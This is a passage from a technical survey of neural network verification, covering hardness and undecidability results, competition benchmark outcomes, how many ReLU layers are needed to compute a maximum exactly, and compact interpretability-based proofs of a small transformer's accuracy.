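Most specifications in verification are universal. The negation of a universal specification is existential, so deciding whether one holds is coNP-complete, and a violation has a short certificate, such as a suitable counterexample. A completed case split certifies that a specification holds, but it may have exponentially many cases, and no known method always produces a shorter certificate. Ladner and colleagues name proofs that others can check as a longer-term goal for the competition.

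The difficulty disappears if the network has no ReLUs and every layer is affine, because the whole network is then one affine map. Linear programming can then decide in polynomial time whether some input satisfying a list of linear inequalities leads to an output satisfying another such list. For this to work, all the inequalities in both lists must hold together. Allowing conditions such as "x₁ = 0 or x₁ = 1" would make the problem hard again, even without ReLUs.

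### From logical formulas to networks

To show that ReLUs alone cause hardness, Bollig therefore allows only "and" in the conditions on inputs and outputs. His proof, which follows work by Marco Sälzer and Martin Lange, starts from 3SAT, a well-known NP-complete problem. A 3SAT formula consists of clauses joined by "and", each made of three variables or negated variables joined by "or". The question is whether some choice of true and false for the variables makes the whole formula true. A small example is

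(X₁ ∨ X₂ ∨ X₃) ∧ (¬X₁ ∨ X₂ ∨ ¬X₃).

Let 1 stand for true and 0 for false. The first clause fails only if all three inputs are 0, so its truth value is 1 − ReLU(1 − x₁ − x₂ − x₃). In the second clause, 1 − x₁ replaces x₁ and 1 − x₃ replaces x₃, which simplifies to 1 − ReLU(x₁ − x₂ + x₃ − 1). A network with two hidden neurons adds the two values:

y = 2 − ReLU(1 − x₁ − x₂ − x₃) − ReLU(x₁ − x₂ + x₃ − 1).

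The output counts the satisfied clauses:

| Input (x₁, x₂, x₃) | First clause | Second clause | y |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, 0) | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| (1, 0, 1) | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| (0, 1, 0) | 1 | 1 | 2 |

The formula is satisfiable exactly if some input made of zeros and ones gives y = 2. Here (0, 1, 0) does.

But a network also accepts fractions, and these can break the correspondence. For example, one formula joins with "and" the eight different clauses that contain each of X₁, X₂ and X₃ once, either plain or negated. Every assignment of true and false violates exactly one clause, so the formula is unsatisfiable and its network returns 7 on every input of zeros and ones. At (0.5, 0.5, 0.5), however, each clause contributes 1 − ReLU(1 − 1.5) = 1, so the network returns 8.

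Bollig excludes fractions with a gadget of two ReLUs for each variable:

b(x) = ReLU(x − 0.5) + ReLU(0.5 − x) − 0.5.

The two ReLUs add up to the distance between x and 0.5, so b(x) is zero only if x is 0 or 1; at x = 0.5, for example, it is −0.5. The network gets one extra output for each variable, and the specification requires all these outputs to be zero. For the first formula, the complete question is whether some input gives y = 2 and b(x₁) = b(x₂) = b(x₃) = 0. These conditions are linear equations joined by "and".

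The network has eight hidden neurons, one for each clause and two for each variable. In general, its size is proportional to that of the formula. A verifier that ran in polynomial time on all ReLU networks, or even just on those with one hidden layer, would therefore solve 3SAT in polynomial time, and with it every other problem in NP.

The competition includes a benchmark made this way. Its designer, Edoardo Manino, generated 50 satisfiable and 50 unsatisfiable formulas with 2 to 100 variables and turned them into networks, so the right answers are known in advance. Ladner and colleagues report that four tools answered all 100 correctly, which is good evidence that those tools are free of certain bugs. But ordinary 3SAT solvers handle random formulas of this size easily, so the result is little evidence of how well the tools would perform on much larger ones.

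### Sigmoid, tanh and Tarski's problem

Smooth activation functions raise the more basic question of whether any algorithm can decide every specification. Bollig considers networks that may use ReLU, sigmoid, the hyperbolic tangent (tanh) and NLReLU, which equals ln(1 + z) for positive z and 0 otherwise. In 2023, Omri Isac and colleagues proved that deciding neural network logic for these functions is equivalent to Tarski's exponential function problem. That problem is to find an algorithm that decides every sentence about real numbers built from addition, multiplication and the exponential function. Bollig's 2026 notes list it as open.

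One half of the equivalence translates networks into Tarski's language. For example, y = σ(z) means the same as y · (1 + e^z) = e^z. The other half has to recover logarithms, exponentials and products from the four activation functions. For r ≥ 1, the logarithm of r is simply NLReLU(r − 1). For r between 0 and 1, Bollig uses the identity

ln(r) = σ⁻¹(r) − 2 · tanh⁻¹(r) + NLReLU(r).

It holds because the three functions on the right consist of logarithms:

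- σ⁻¹(r) = ln(r) − ln(1 − r)
- 2 · tanh⁻¹(r) = ln(1 + r) − ln(1 − r)
- NLReLU(r) = ln(1 + r)

Everything except ln(r) cancels. The logic can express the inverse functions because it treats a network as a relation between inputs and outputs, so it can write s = σ⁻¹(r) as σ(s) = r. Inverting the logarithm gives the exponential function, and the identity x · y = e^(ln x + ln y) then gives multiplication for positive numbers.

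The equivalence applies to the full logic, with all four functions and any arrangement of quantifiers. A verifier can still prove many individual specifications by enclosing each curve between straight lines. If the bounds are too loose, it splits the input range into shorter pieces and draws new lines. On a bounded region, this can succeed if the specification holds with some margin, but the splitting may never end if the output just touches the permitted limit.

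The 2026 competition included networks that predict how electricity should flow through a power grid. The parts that check the predictions contain sigmoid, sine, cosine and quadratic functions. According to Ladner and colleagues, α,β-CROWN solved 68 of the 69 tasks involving these networks, 62 of them with a proof.

### Recurrent networks

A recurrent network reads a sequence one vector at a time, and at each step one layer computes a new vector of hidden values from the previous one and the next input. Such a network might read an email word by word and return a spam score. The emptiness problem is to decide whether any sequence, of any length, gets a score of at least ½. Bollig proves that this is undecidable for recurrent networks with ReLU in the hidden layer and sigmoid at the output, which means that no algorithm can answer the question correctly for every such network, even with unlimited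 time.

The proof uses probabilistic finite automata, machines that move at random between finitely many states as they read letters. A recurrent network can store the probability of each state as a hidden value and update all these probabilities exactly, so the proof only needs to show that questions about such automata are undecidable.

Bollig does this with Post's correspondence problem, which is known to be undecidable. Its input is two rules that each replace every letter of an alphabet with a string of zeros and ones. The problem is to decide whether some word becomes the same string under both rules. An automaton can encode such a string in its probability p of being in a final state, by changing p to (u + p)/2 for each digit u. Starting from 0, the digits 1, 1, 0 lead to 0.5, 0.75 and 0.375. In binary, 0.375 is 0.011, which has the digits in reverse order after the point.

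If p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities for the two rules, a combined automaton can reach a final state with probability p = ½(p₁ + 1 − p₂). This equals ½ if and only if p₁ = p₂. After a small adjustment to the rules, that happens only if the two strings are the same, so an algorithm that could tell whether any word gives exactly ½ would solve Post's problem. Bollig then builds an automaton with probability p(1 − p) to replace "exactly" with "at least", since this probability reaches ¼ only when p is ½.

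The argument needs sequences of unlimited length and numbers with unlimited precision, since every letter can add digits. If the length has a fixed limit, writing out the steps one after another, which Albarghouthi calls unrolling, produces an ordinary feed-forward network. One of Bollig's exercises limits precision by replacing ReLU in the hidden layer with a step function that returns only 0 or 1. Emptiness is then decidable, because there are only finitely many possible hidden vectors and a program can explore them all.

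### Transformers

Transformers, the architecture behind current language models, also process sequences, but each position can draw on values from other positions through weighted averages, a mechanism called attention. Jorge Pérez, Pablo Barceló and Javier Marinkovic proved in 2021 that transformers are Turing-complete, meaning they can carry out any computation a computer can. The proof assumes numbers of unlimited precision, unlimited output steps, and hard attention, which puts all the weight on the positions with the highest score. Under these assumptions, questions such as whether a transformer ever stops producing output are undecidable. Bollig writes that general positive results on decidability have yet to be explored, and that the challenge is to find restricted architectures for which interesting properties can be decided.

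The prospects for checking a transformer are better if the input length is fixed and it computes its answer in a single pass. With hard attention and ReLU, it computes its output through additions, multiplications and comparisons, so Tarski's theorem on real arithmetic with products applies. Practical transformers usually compute their attention weights with softmax, which contains the exponential function. Their specifications therefore involve real arithmetic with exponentiation, and whether that theory is decidable is Tarski's open problem.

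The competition tests robustness on two image transformers with two or three layers and about 70,000 parameters. Ladner and colleagues report that α,β-CROWN proved 123 of the 200 specifications. Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200, but this benchmark is a poor test of whether such answers are right because its designers had removed images for which an attack found a counterexample. A program that always answered "holds" would probably score well. ACT also gave ten incorrect or unsupported answers on other benchmarks.

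### What worst-case hardness means in practice

NP-hardness applies to algorithms that must work on all networks. If P and NP differ, every complete verifier takes more than polynomial time on some family of ReLU networks. This doesn't imply that a particular network is hard to verify, or that large networks are harder than small ones.

In the main track of 2026, α,β-CROWN solved 3,164 of 3,373 tasks, or 94%. Ladner and colleagues give its results for each benchmark, and a selection shows how little they depend on size:

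| Task | Parameters | Inputs | Solved by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stability of a quadrotor drone's controller | 275 | 6 | 80 of 80 |
| Classifying sentences | 4,000 | 30 | 1,080 of 1,080 |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 5 | 186 of 186 |
| Image transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 123 of 200 |
| Recognising 100 kinds of object | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 160 of 200 |
| Generating road images | 0.5–68 million | 5 | 20 of 21 |
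| VGG16, a well-known image classifier | 138 million | 150,528 | 18 of 18 |

The network with 275 parameters was among the hardest for most tools. Only α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck solved more than 9 of its 80 tasks. VGG16 has half a million times as many parameters, yet α,β-CROWN proved every specification for it, including some that allow changes to all 150,528 input values. The road-image networks are also large, but only five numbers vary, so the space to search is small.

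When researchers first verified the collision-avoidance networks, tasks took from seconds to days, and some runs never finished. In 2026, three tools solved all 186 tasks with a limit of 116 seconds per task.

The overall rate of 94% does not estimate the chance of success on a new problem. The sentence classifiers account for almost a third of all tasks, and without them the rate falls to 91%. The designers of several image benchmarks removed tasks that simple bounds could solve, which lowers the rate. Proposers also must fit each benchmark into six hours of total computing time, and some simplified their networks to suit verifiers.

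Results from SuperSimple, a deliberately simple entry, suggest that proofs are harder to produce than counterexamples. It runs projected gradient descent and then computes linear bounds, without splitting. It found 1,007 counterexamples, 85% as many as α,β-CROWN, but only 544 proofs, 27% as many. This fits the theoretical asymmetry between finding a violation and ruling one out, though benchmark designers also widen the gap when they filter out easy proofs.

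Better software still makes a considerable difference. Vibecheck came second with 3,108 solved tasks and no recorded wrong answers. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University built it in two months with Claude Code, an AI coding tool.

Exponential growth is still visible on networks trained to be provably robust. Konstantin Kaulen ran α,β-CROWN on 60,000 robustness specifications for six such image classifiers, with a limit of 1,000 seconds for each. It reached no answer on 2,994 of them, about 5%. He then assembled 60 tasks for the competition, of which 24 had taken up to 100 seconds, 18 had taken between 100 and 1,000 seconds, and 18 had gone unanswered. α,β-CROWN solved 38 of the 60 there, and no other tool solved more than 33.

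## Computing a maximum exactly

The claim that a network N computes the maximum of n numbers has one of the shortest specifications in neural network logic:

∀x₁, …, xₙ, y. (N(x₁, …, xₙ) = y ⇒ y = max(x₁, …, xₙ))

The specification requires the network's output to equal the maximum of its inputs x₁, …, xₙ exactly, for every vector of n real numbers. A counterexample is an input for which the output is smaller than some xᵢ or larger than all of them.

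The sorting specification is longer. Bollig writes one formula for each possible rearrangement of the inputs and joins them with "or" to say that the outputs are one of these rearrangements. Ten inputs have 3,628,800 rearrangements, so the full formula is enormous, though the idea is simple. The last output of a correct sorter is the maximum, so a sorter always contains a network for the maximum. For two inputs, a network for the maximum also gives a sorter. If h = ReLU(x₁ − x₂), the larger input is x₂ + h and the smaller is x₁ − h.

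Both functions are good test cases, though neither is a typical learning task. The right answer is known for every input, so one can compute a network's error on all of them, not just on a labelled sample. One can also make the task harder by adding inputs to the function. Researchers have trained small transformers to find a maximum for the same reasons, as the next section describes.

### Proving Network A correct with four runs

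Network A computes x₂ + ReLU(x₁ − x₂), which always equals the larger input. Another proof of this needs only four runs of the network, and shows what must be known before tests can prove anything.

The first hidden neuron of Network A switches on or off along the line x₁ = x₂, and the other two do so along the line x₂ = 0. These two lines cut the plane into four wedges that meet at the origin. Within each wedge, Network A is linear, because it has no biases. The maximum is linear there too, because the same input is the larger one throughout the wedge. Two linear functions that agree on both edges of a wedge agree everywhere inside it, so it is enough to test one point on each of the four half-lines between the wedges:

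| Input | h₁ | h₂ | h₃ | Output | Larger input |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| (1, 1) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| (−1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (−1, −1) | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 | −1 |

The last two columns agree, so Network A meets the specification for all real inputs. The proof depends on knowing where the wedges are, because four correct outputs alone would show only that the network is right at those four points.

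### Where Network B goes wrong

Network B came within 0.21 of the maximum on all three inputs tried so far: (3, 2), (4, 9) and (4, 93). But at (10, 0) its hidden values are 3.3, 0 and 10.3, so its output is 0.24 · 3.3 + 0.97 · 10.3 + 0.07 = 10.853, which is 0.853 too high. At (−5, −5) all three hidden neurons output 0, so the network returns its output bias, 0.07, instead of −5.

To find the largest error on a region, one can divide the region into pieces on which the error is an affine function. For inputs between 0 and 10, the first hidden neuron never switches off, and the other two divide the square into three triangles:

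| Part of the square | Output of Network B minus the larger input | Range |
|---|---|---|
| x₂ ≥ x₁ | 0.07 − 0.0048x₁ − 0.0028x₂ | −0.006 to 0.07 |
| x₂ ≤ x₁, second neuron on | 0.07 − 0.0057x₁ − 0.0019x₂ | −0.006 to 0.07 |
| x₂ ≤ x₁, second neuron off | 0.07 + 0.0783x₁ − 0.9511x₂ | 0.011 to 0.853 |

An affine function on a triangle takes its largest and smallest values at the corners. The three triangles have five distinct corners, and of these, (10, 0) has the largest error, 0.853. This is therefore the largest error on the whole square.

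The second neuron switches off when x₂ falls below about 0.088x₁. It was on at all three earlier test inputs, so those tests gave no information about the third triangle, where the network fails.

### Tolerances and input regions

Network B is useless by the exact specification, but it may be good enough for someone who can live with an error of 1. To express that, one adds an input region and a tolerance ε:

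∀x₁, x₂, y. (B(x₁, x₂) = y ∧ 0 ≤ x₁ ≤ 10 ∧ 0 ≤ x₂ ≤ 10 ⇒ x₁ − ε ≤ y ∧ x₂ − ε ≤ y ∧ (y ≤ x₁ + ε ∨ y ≤ x₂ + ε))

The part after the arrow means that y differs from the larger input by at most ε. The sentence is true for ε = 0.853 and false for any smaller ε, such as 0.85.

The tolerance the network can meet depends on the region. If we also require x₂ to be at least a tenth of x₁, the second neuron is always on and a tolerance of 0.07 is enough. No tolerance is enough if we allow all real inputs, because the error grows without limit. For positive t, it is 0.07 + 0.0783t at (t, 0) and t + 0.07 at (−t, −t).

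The tolerance can also depend on the input. For all non-negative inputs, however large, Network B's output differs from the larger input by at most 0.07 plus 8% of that input. This condition is still linear, so the logic can express it. A verifier cannot determine whether 8% is acceptable, because that depends on what the network is for.

### How many hidden layers a maximum needs

Network A has one hidden layer and computes the maximum of two inputs. The obvious way to handle more inputs is a tournament, in which one hidden layer computes the maximum of each pair, the next does the same with the results, and so on. This takes two hidden layers for four inputs, three for eight, and ⌈log₂ n⌉ for n, where the brackets mean rounding up.

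A ReLU network needs more than one hidden layer to compute the maximum of even three inputs exactly. The graph of the maximum has a crease where x₁ = x₂, but only while x₃ is smaller than both. In a network with one hidden layer, each neuron adds a crease of uniform sharpness along an entire plane. Other neurons can strengthen or cancel that crease only along the whole plane, so the network cannot make it stop partway. Mukherjee and Basu gave the first proof of this result in 2017. Safran (2026), in *A Depth Hierarchy for Computing the Maximum in ReLU Networks*, points out that their proof did not account for neurons whose creases cancel each other, and gives a complete proof.

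If k hidden layers are enough to compute the maximum of n + 1 numbers, they are also enough to compute any function that a ReLU network with n inputs can compute. ReLU networks compute exactly the continuous, piecewise linear functions, and Wang and Sun proved in 2005 that every such function of n variables is a sum of finitely many terms, each of which is plus or minus the maximum of n + 1 affine functions. A network with k hidden layers can compute each term, and running these networks in parallel and adding their outputs gives the whole function.

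In 2021, Hertrich and colleagues conjectured that no network can compute the maximum of n numbers with fewer hidden layers than the tournament's ⌈log₂ n⌉. The smallest open case was five inputs, which would need three hidden layers if the conjecture held. In 2023, Haase, Hertrich and Loho proved the conjecture for the restricted case of networks whose weights are all integers.

It is false for general weights. In *Better neural network expressivity* (2025), Bakaev, Hertrich and colleagues built a network with two hidden layers that computes the maximum of five numbers. By using such networks inside deeper ones, they reduced the number of hidden layers for n inputs to ⌈log₃(n − 2)⌉ + 1.

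### Searching for two-layer networks

In July 2026, Rueß and colleagues (2026), in *Shallower ReLU Network Representations via Exact Linear Algebra*, extended the result from five inputs to twelve with a computer search. Their building blocks have the form

max(a sum of k pairwise maxima, another sum of k pairwise maxima).

The first hidden layer computes the pairwise maxima, and the second compares the two sums. The search is for fractions to multiply many such blocks by so that they add up to the maximum of all n inputs.

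To check such an identity for every real input, Rueß and colleagues use the fact that reordering the inputs does not change their maximum. They average each block over all orders of the inputs, so they only need to check inputs sorted from smallest to largest. On sorted inputs, every pairwise maximum is the input with the larger index, and each block becomes a linear expression plus some ReLU terms. The multipliers must make the ReLU terms cancel and leave exactly xₙ. This requirement gives a finite system of linear equations, which a computer can solve in exact fractions. A separate program then checks the solution.

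The new networks also shorten deeper ones. The table shows how many inputs each construction can handle:

| Hidden layers | Tournament | Bakaev and colleagues | Rueß and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 5 | 12 |
| 3 | 8 | 11 | 72 |
| 4 | 16 | 29 | 432 |

In *Representing MAX functions using two-hidden-layer ReLU networks*, Wang and Basu (2026) independently found different networks for five to eight inputs. Their system for eight inputs has 21,953 equations and 193,623 unknowns. They could not solve the systems for nine and ten inputs exactly in the computing time they had.

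A solution of this size proves the claim but explains little. *A Hand-Checkable Proof That Two Hidden ReLU Layers Compute the Maximum* (Myrisiotis, 2026) gives an identity for six inputs that a person can check on paper. It places the inputs at the corners of a hexagon and uses only the maxima of pairs of inputs that are one or two steps apart. The identity adds and subtracts the absolute values of 39 combinations of these maxima. Rotating the hexagon does not change the identity, so we can assume the largest input is at a particular corner, and most of the terms then cancel. This identity was also found by computer, but the proof does not rely on a computer.

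None of this showed what happens for larger n. Wang and Basu still considered it completely open whether any fixed number of layers would be enough. Rueß and colleagues conjectured that two layers are always enough, but thought that current techniques probably could not prove it.

### Building a simplex from pyramids

In October 2026, Brunck and colleagues proved the conjecture that two hidden layers are enough to compute the maximum of any number of inputs, and therefore anything that a ReLU network of any depth can compute. Tallavarjula and Rastegar proved the same theorem at about the same time.

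The proof translates functions into polytopes, which are flat-sided solids such as cubes and pyramids. Every polytope has a support function, which maps an input x to the largest value of p₁x₁ + … + pₙxₙ over all points p in the polytope. Because this expression is linear in p, it always reaches its largest value at a corner. The simplex is the polytope with corners (1, 0, …, 0), (0, 1, 0, …, 0) and so on, which is a triangle for three inputs and a tetrahedron for four. At its i-th corner the expression equals xᵢ, so the support function of the simplex is the maximum of the inputs.

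Adding two support functions corresponds to adding their shapes, which means adding every point of one shape to every point of the other. Taking the maximum of the functions corresponds to forming the smallest convex shape that contains both. A first hidden layer can make line segments and add them. If the segments point in independent directions, their sum is a parallelepiped, or slanted box. A second hidden layer can join this box to a point, which makes a pyramid with the box as its base, called a "paramid" by Brunck and colleagues. The task is to build a simplex by adding and subtracting paramids.

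Cutting a shape into pieces requires no extra layers. If a polytope is the union of two others, its support function is the sum of theirs minus the support function of the overlap. With four inputs, this is already enough. Take a triangular prism and cut it into a tetrahedron and a pyramid with a parallelogram as its base. The two pieces share a triangle, and the prism itself is the sum of a triangle and a segment. Written as functions, this becomes

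max(x₁, x₂, x₃, x₄) = max(x₁, x₂, x₃) + max(0, x₄ − x₁) + max(x₂, x₃, x₄) − max(x₄, max(x₂, x₃) + max(0, x₄ − x₁)).

At (1, 2, 3, 4), the right-hand side is 3 + 3 + 4 − 6 = 4. The last term is the pyramid, which two hidden layers can compute, and each of the other terms involves at most three inputs. The tournament already computes the maximum of four inputs with two layers, so this identity doesn't reduce the number of layers by itself. But it has the form used in the general proof, which combines pyramids with flat leftovers that correspond to maxima of fewer inputs. By induction, two layers can compute the leftovers.

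For more inputs, a single cut is not enough. Brunck and colleagues enlarge the simplex by a factor of n, centre it at the origin, and cut it by the signs of the coordinates. The regions with exactly one negative coordinate are n copies of the original simplex. The other regions are sums of flatter shapes, so they count as leftovers.

The harder step is to assemble these regions from pyramids. The proof uses a large family of overlapping pyramids, some added and some subtracted. At almost every point, most of them cancel, and the remaining total depends only on how many of the point's coordinates are positive. On each of the n copies of the simplex, this total is (n − 1)!, up to a sign that all the copies share. The whole family therefore equals n · (n − 1)! = n! copies of the simplex plus leftovers, and dividing by n! gives the maximum.

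The same paper gives a second proof that starts from the boundary. A polytope is determined by its faces, apart from flat leftovers. So once one has built every face of a larger simplex from pyramids, it remains to show that something made of pyramids has exactly those faces. This amounts to filling a hollow shape with boxes, a problem for which topologists have well-developed tools.

AI systems contributed to both proofs. For the first, Brunck and colleagues devised the outline, and Claude Opus 5.5 calculated small cases, found patterns and proposed the constructions behind two central lemmas. The model then translated the proof into Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Lean cannot check whether a formal statement means what its readers think it means, so Brunck and colleagues compared the Lean definitions and theorem statement with their own. Anyone verifying a network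 needs to make the same kind of comparison, because a machine-checked proof of the wrong specification does not show that the network behaves as intended.

### The cost in neurons

The theorem limits the number of layers but not their width, which is the number of neurons in each. In *Two Hidden Layers Suffice*, Zimmermann (2026) estimates that applying the construction of Brunck and colleagues directly takes a second layer whose width grows like 2^(cn²) for some constant c > 0. His own smaller version, the Caterpillar Net, is named after the caterpillar-shaped trees that determine which inputs each neuron compares. He found it by having AI coding tools search for proofs in Lean. Its first hidden layer has n(n − 1)/2 + n + 1 neurons, which is O(n²), or at most a constant times n² for large n. Its second has width 2^O(n log n).

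Zimmermann's formulas give exact widths, which one can compare with a tournament of copies of Network A:

| Inputs | Tournament | Caterpillar Net |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 layers, 9 neurons in all | 11 and 314 neurons |
| 6 | 3 layers, 17 neurons in all | 22 and 315,872 neurons |
| 10 | 4 layers, 31 neurons in all | 56 and about 1.25 trillion neurons |

These numbers are upper limits, and they are far from the best possible, at least for small n. Myrisiotis's hexagon network computes the maximum of six numbers with layers of 17 and 41 neurons. Nobody knows whether the exponential growth is necessary.

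Safran proves that if a network with two hidden layers computes the maximum of n inputs exactly, at least one of those layers must have about n²/8 neurons, which for 100 inputs means at least 1,224. He first removes the biases, which may double the width, and then links each neuron of the first layer to a pair of inputs on which it depends. If there are too few neurons, many pairs remain unlinked, and by a theorem about graphs, there are three inputs with no linked pair among them. Every neuron of the first layer then depends on some input outside this trio. Safran makes the outside inputs so negative that each of these neurons either stays on or stays off, whatever the trio's values. The first layer is then an affine map, so the one remaining hidden layer would have to compute the maximum of the trio, which is impossible.

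Repeating the argument for deeper networks gives lower bounds on width that shrink with each added layer. The width must grow at least like n^(4/3) with three hidden layers and at least like n^(8/7) with four.

*A Witnessing Duality for ReLU Network Depth* (Myrisiotis, 2026) constructs networks that are a compromise between the two extremes. They have O(log n/log log n) hidden layers, slightly fewer than a tournament needs, and the length of their complete description is polynomial in n. No construction with only two hidden layers is known to be that compact.

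### Why the weights must be fractions

The proof has another limitation because its division by n! requires non-integer weights. With integer weights, the original conjecture is true, so the tournament is optimal and two hidden layers can compute the maximum of at most four inputs.

Averkov, Hojny and Merkert generalised this in 2025. If a prime number p divides none of the denominators of the weights, the network needs at least ⌈logₚ n⌉ hidden layers. Two hidden layers can therefore be enough for n inputs only if every prime p with p² < n divides at least one denominator. For ten inputs these primes are 2 and 3, and for 26 inputs they are 2, 3 and 5. Brunck and colleagues conclude that the weights need at least roughly √n bits of precision, while their construction uses a number of bits polynomial in n.

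A two-layer network can compute the maximum of five or six numbers exactly if its weights can be multiples of one half. Cheng (2026), in *Integral Multipliers and Arithmetic Obstructions for Two-Hidden-Layer ReLU Maxima*, shows that such a network with integer weights can compute twice the maximum of six numbers, though not the maximum itself. Halving the output weights then gives the maximum. For seven numbers, a two-layer network with integer weights can compute six times the maximum. The smallest possible multiple is either two or six, and Cheng leaves open which.

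This affects networks on real computers, which usually store each weight as an integer multiplied or divided by a power of two. The denominators are therefore never divisible by 3, so no network stored this way can compute the maximum of ten or more numbers exactly with two hidden layers, even if it runs without rounding. Such a network exists for six numbers, and whether one exists for seven depends on Cheng's open question.

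When an architecture cannot meet a specification, every network with that architecture has a counterexample, but finding one may still be hard. For the maximum, Myrisiotis gives an algorithm, called a refuter, that takes any network with integer weights, at most K hidden layers and more than 2^K inputs, and returns an input on which the output is not the maximum. For each fixed K, its running time is guaranteed to be polynomial in the length of the network's description, which is not true of a general verifier.

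### Exact and approximate maxima

All of these limits concern exact computation. It has been known since the late 1980s that a network with one sufficiently wide hidden layer can approximate any continuous function on a bounded region as closely as one likes. One hidden layer is therefore enough to compute the maximum of numbers between 0 and 1 to within any tolerance above zero, although computing the maximum of even three numbers exactly requires two hidden layers.

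Approximating the maximum may also need fewer neurons than computing it exactly. Safran cites an earlier construction with two hidden layers and a width of about n² whose average squared error can be made arbitrarily small by increasing the weights. No known network of comparable size computes the maximum exactly with two hidden layers. But a small average error does not guarantee that a network meets a specification that limits the error on every input, because the error may still be large on a few rare inputs.

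Restricting the inputs helps much less if the output must be exact. Safran shows that a network that computes the exact maximum for all inputs between 0 and 1 can be turned into one that does so for all real inputs, with the same number of layers and at most twice the width.

Allowing a fixed error on all real inputs does not reduce the required number of layers either. Suppose a network is always within ε of the maximum. If we multiply an input by a large number t, run the network, and divide the output by t, the result is within ε/t of the original input's maximum. As t grows, both the error and the influence of the biases shrink to zero, so the same network with its biases set to zero computes the maximum exactly. A network with one hidden layer therefore can't stay within even a million of the maximum of three numbers on all real inputs.

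## Proving how well a trained network finds a maximum

A network that has learned to find a maximum from examples usually makes a few mistakes, so the exact specification is false of it. If the inputs come from a finite set, one can still prove a lower bound on its accuracy. For a network N, a finite set X of inputs and a number b between 0 and 1, the statement to prove is

(number of inputs x in X with N(x) = max(x)) / (number of inputs in X) ≥ b.

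With b = 1, this is the exact specification restricted to X. With b = 0, every network satisfies it, and researchers call such a bound vacuous.

Test accuracy, measured on 10,000 inputs drawn at random from X, estimates the true accuracy to within 1.4 percentage points with 95% confidence, however large X is. A proved bound has no such chance of error, but it is difficult to prove one without running the network on every input in X. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) proved such bounds by first working out how their networks find the maximum. They used mechanistic interpretability, the study of the algorithms that trained networks have learned.

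### The Max-of-K task

Gross and colleagues trained 151 small transformers, each from different random starting weights, to find the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. There are 64⁴ (about 16.8 million) possible inputs. Each network was trained on 384,000 random inputs, less than 2.5% of the total, and the networks' average accuracy on all possible inputs was 99.92%.

Each network has about 8,300 weights, a single attention layer and no ReLU neurons. It computes a score for each of the 64 possible answers and chooses the answer with the highest score. Apart from a small effect of the order of the inputs, the score of a possible answer c is

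score(c) = D(q, c) + a₁V(t₁, c) + a₂V(t₂, c) + a₃V(t₃, c) + a₄V(t₄, c).

Here t₁ to t₄ are the inputs, and q is another name for the last one, t₄. V(t, c) is the amount that an input t adds to the score of c. The attention weights a₁ to a₄, which are positive and add up to 1, determine how much each input counts. The network computes them by giving each input an attention score that depends on that input and on q, then applying softmax to the scores. D(q, c) is the contribution from the last input that bypasses attention.

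The trained networks all use these parts in much the same way. Increasing an input by 1 multiplies its attention weight, relative to the others, by about 3.4, almost regardless of q. V copies t, in the sense that V(t, c) is largest when c = t, for every t above about 6, and D is small. On the inputs 10, 25, 40 and 30, nearly all the attention therefore goes to 40, and 40 gets the highest score. Inputs are harder when other numbers are close to the maximum. On 39, 39, 40 and 39, the 40 gets only about 53% of the attention.

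### From every sequence to every triple

Each proof consists of a program and a mathematical argument written on paper. The program computes a number b from the weights of any network with this architecture. The argument shows that b is never higher than the network's true accuracy. Running the program on a particular network completes the proof for that network. Gross and colleagues measure a proof's length by the number of arithmetic operations in this run, and they call short proofs compact.

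The brute-force proof runs the network on all 16.8 million sequences and counts the correct answers. This gives an exact bound and takes about 2^47 (140 trillion) operations. Gross says in *40 - Jason Gross on Compact Proofs and Interpretability* (Filan, 2025), a podcast interview, that this is only a minute or so of computing. But each number added to the input means 64 times as many sequences to check.

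The first shortcut uses the formula for the scores. Suppose the largest input is m and we want to check that m scores higher than a wrong answer c. Each attention weight is a positive number divided by the same total, so we can multiply both scores by that total without changing which is higher. The comparison then depends on the sign of a sum with one term for each input, where each term depends only on that input, q, m and c. With m and q fixed, the worst way to fill the remaining places is to repeat whichever number has the worst term.

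The program therefore only has to check sequences with at most three different numbers: the maximum, the last number and one other. For the sequence (10, 25, 40, 30), these include (10, 10, 40, 30) and (25, 25, 40, 30). If the network is right on all such sequences built from the original four numbers, it is right on the original sequence. The program also assumes the least favourable order of the inputs, so it doesn't need to try every order.

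Gross and colleagues call this the cubic proof because there are at most 64³ combinations of three numbers. It takes about 2^25 operations, four million times fewer than brute force, and proves an average accuracy of at least 95.3%. This bound is below the true accuracy of 99.92% because a single failure on a simplified sequence makes the program count every sequence that depends on it as wrong.

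### From triples to pairs

To shorten the proof further, the program must avoid processing three numbers together. Gross and colleagues tried 100 ways to do this, all of which use more of what is known about the network. Adding the brute-force and cubic proofs makes 102 strategies.

Inputs far below the maximum get very little attention, so the program can treat them as a group and assume that each has the most harmful V in the group. If the runner-up is too close to the maximum for this to work, the program counts the sequence as wrong. The direct contribution D is small, so the program can replace it with its worst value over all last numbers instead of considering each one separately.

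Taking worst cases separately can make a bound much weaker. Suppose two quantities depend on y. When y = 1, the first is 0 and the second is 10, and when y = 2, the values are swapped. Their sum is always 10, but adding their separate minimums gives 0. If the second quantity depends mostly on y and only slightly on a third variable, one can average it over the third variable, add that average to the first quantity, and then minimize this sum and the remainder separately. In the example, this gives the correct value of 10. This trick raises the basic sub-cubic proof's average bound from 34.9% to 70.2%.

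The table of attention scores has 64 rows, one for each possible last number, and 64 columns, one for each number that may receive attention. Its rows are nearly identical, so a single row describes most of it. Using this approximation and a similar one for D, the program proves 61.0%. A variant that also avoids multiplying out the matrices behind these two tables proves only 28.3%. The variant should be useful in larger networks, but at this size it saves almost no operations.

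Gross and colleagues then trained another 604 networks on longer sequences and, in one case, a larger range of numbers. These are the averages for the main types of proof:

| Inputs | Range | Accuracy | Cubic bound | Sub-cubic bound | Operations: brute force, cubic, sub-cubic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0–63 | 99.92% | 95.3% | 70.2% | 2^47, 2^25, 2^21 |
| 5 | 0–63 | 99.90% | 94.1% | 70.5% | 2^54, 2^26, 2^22 |
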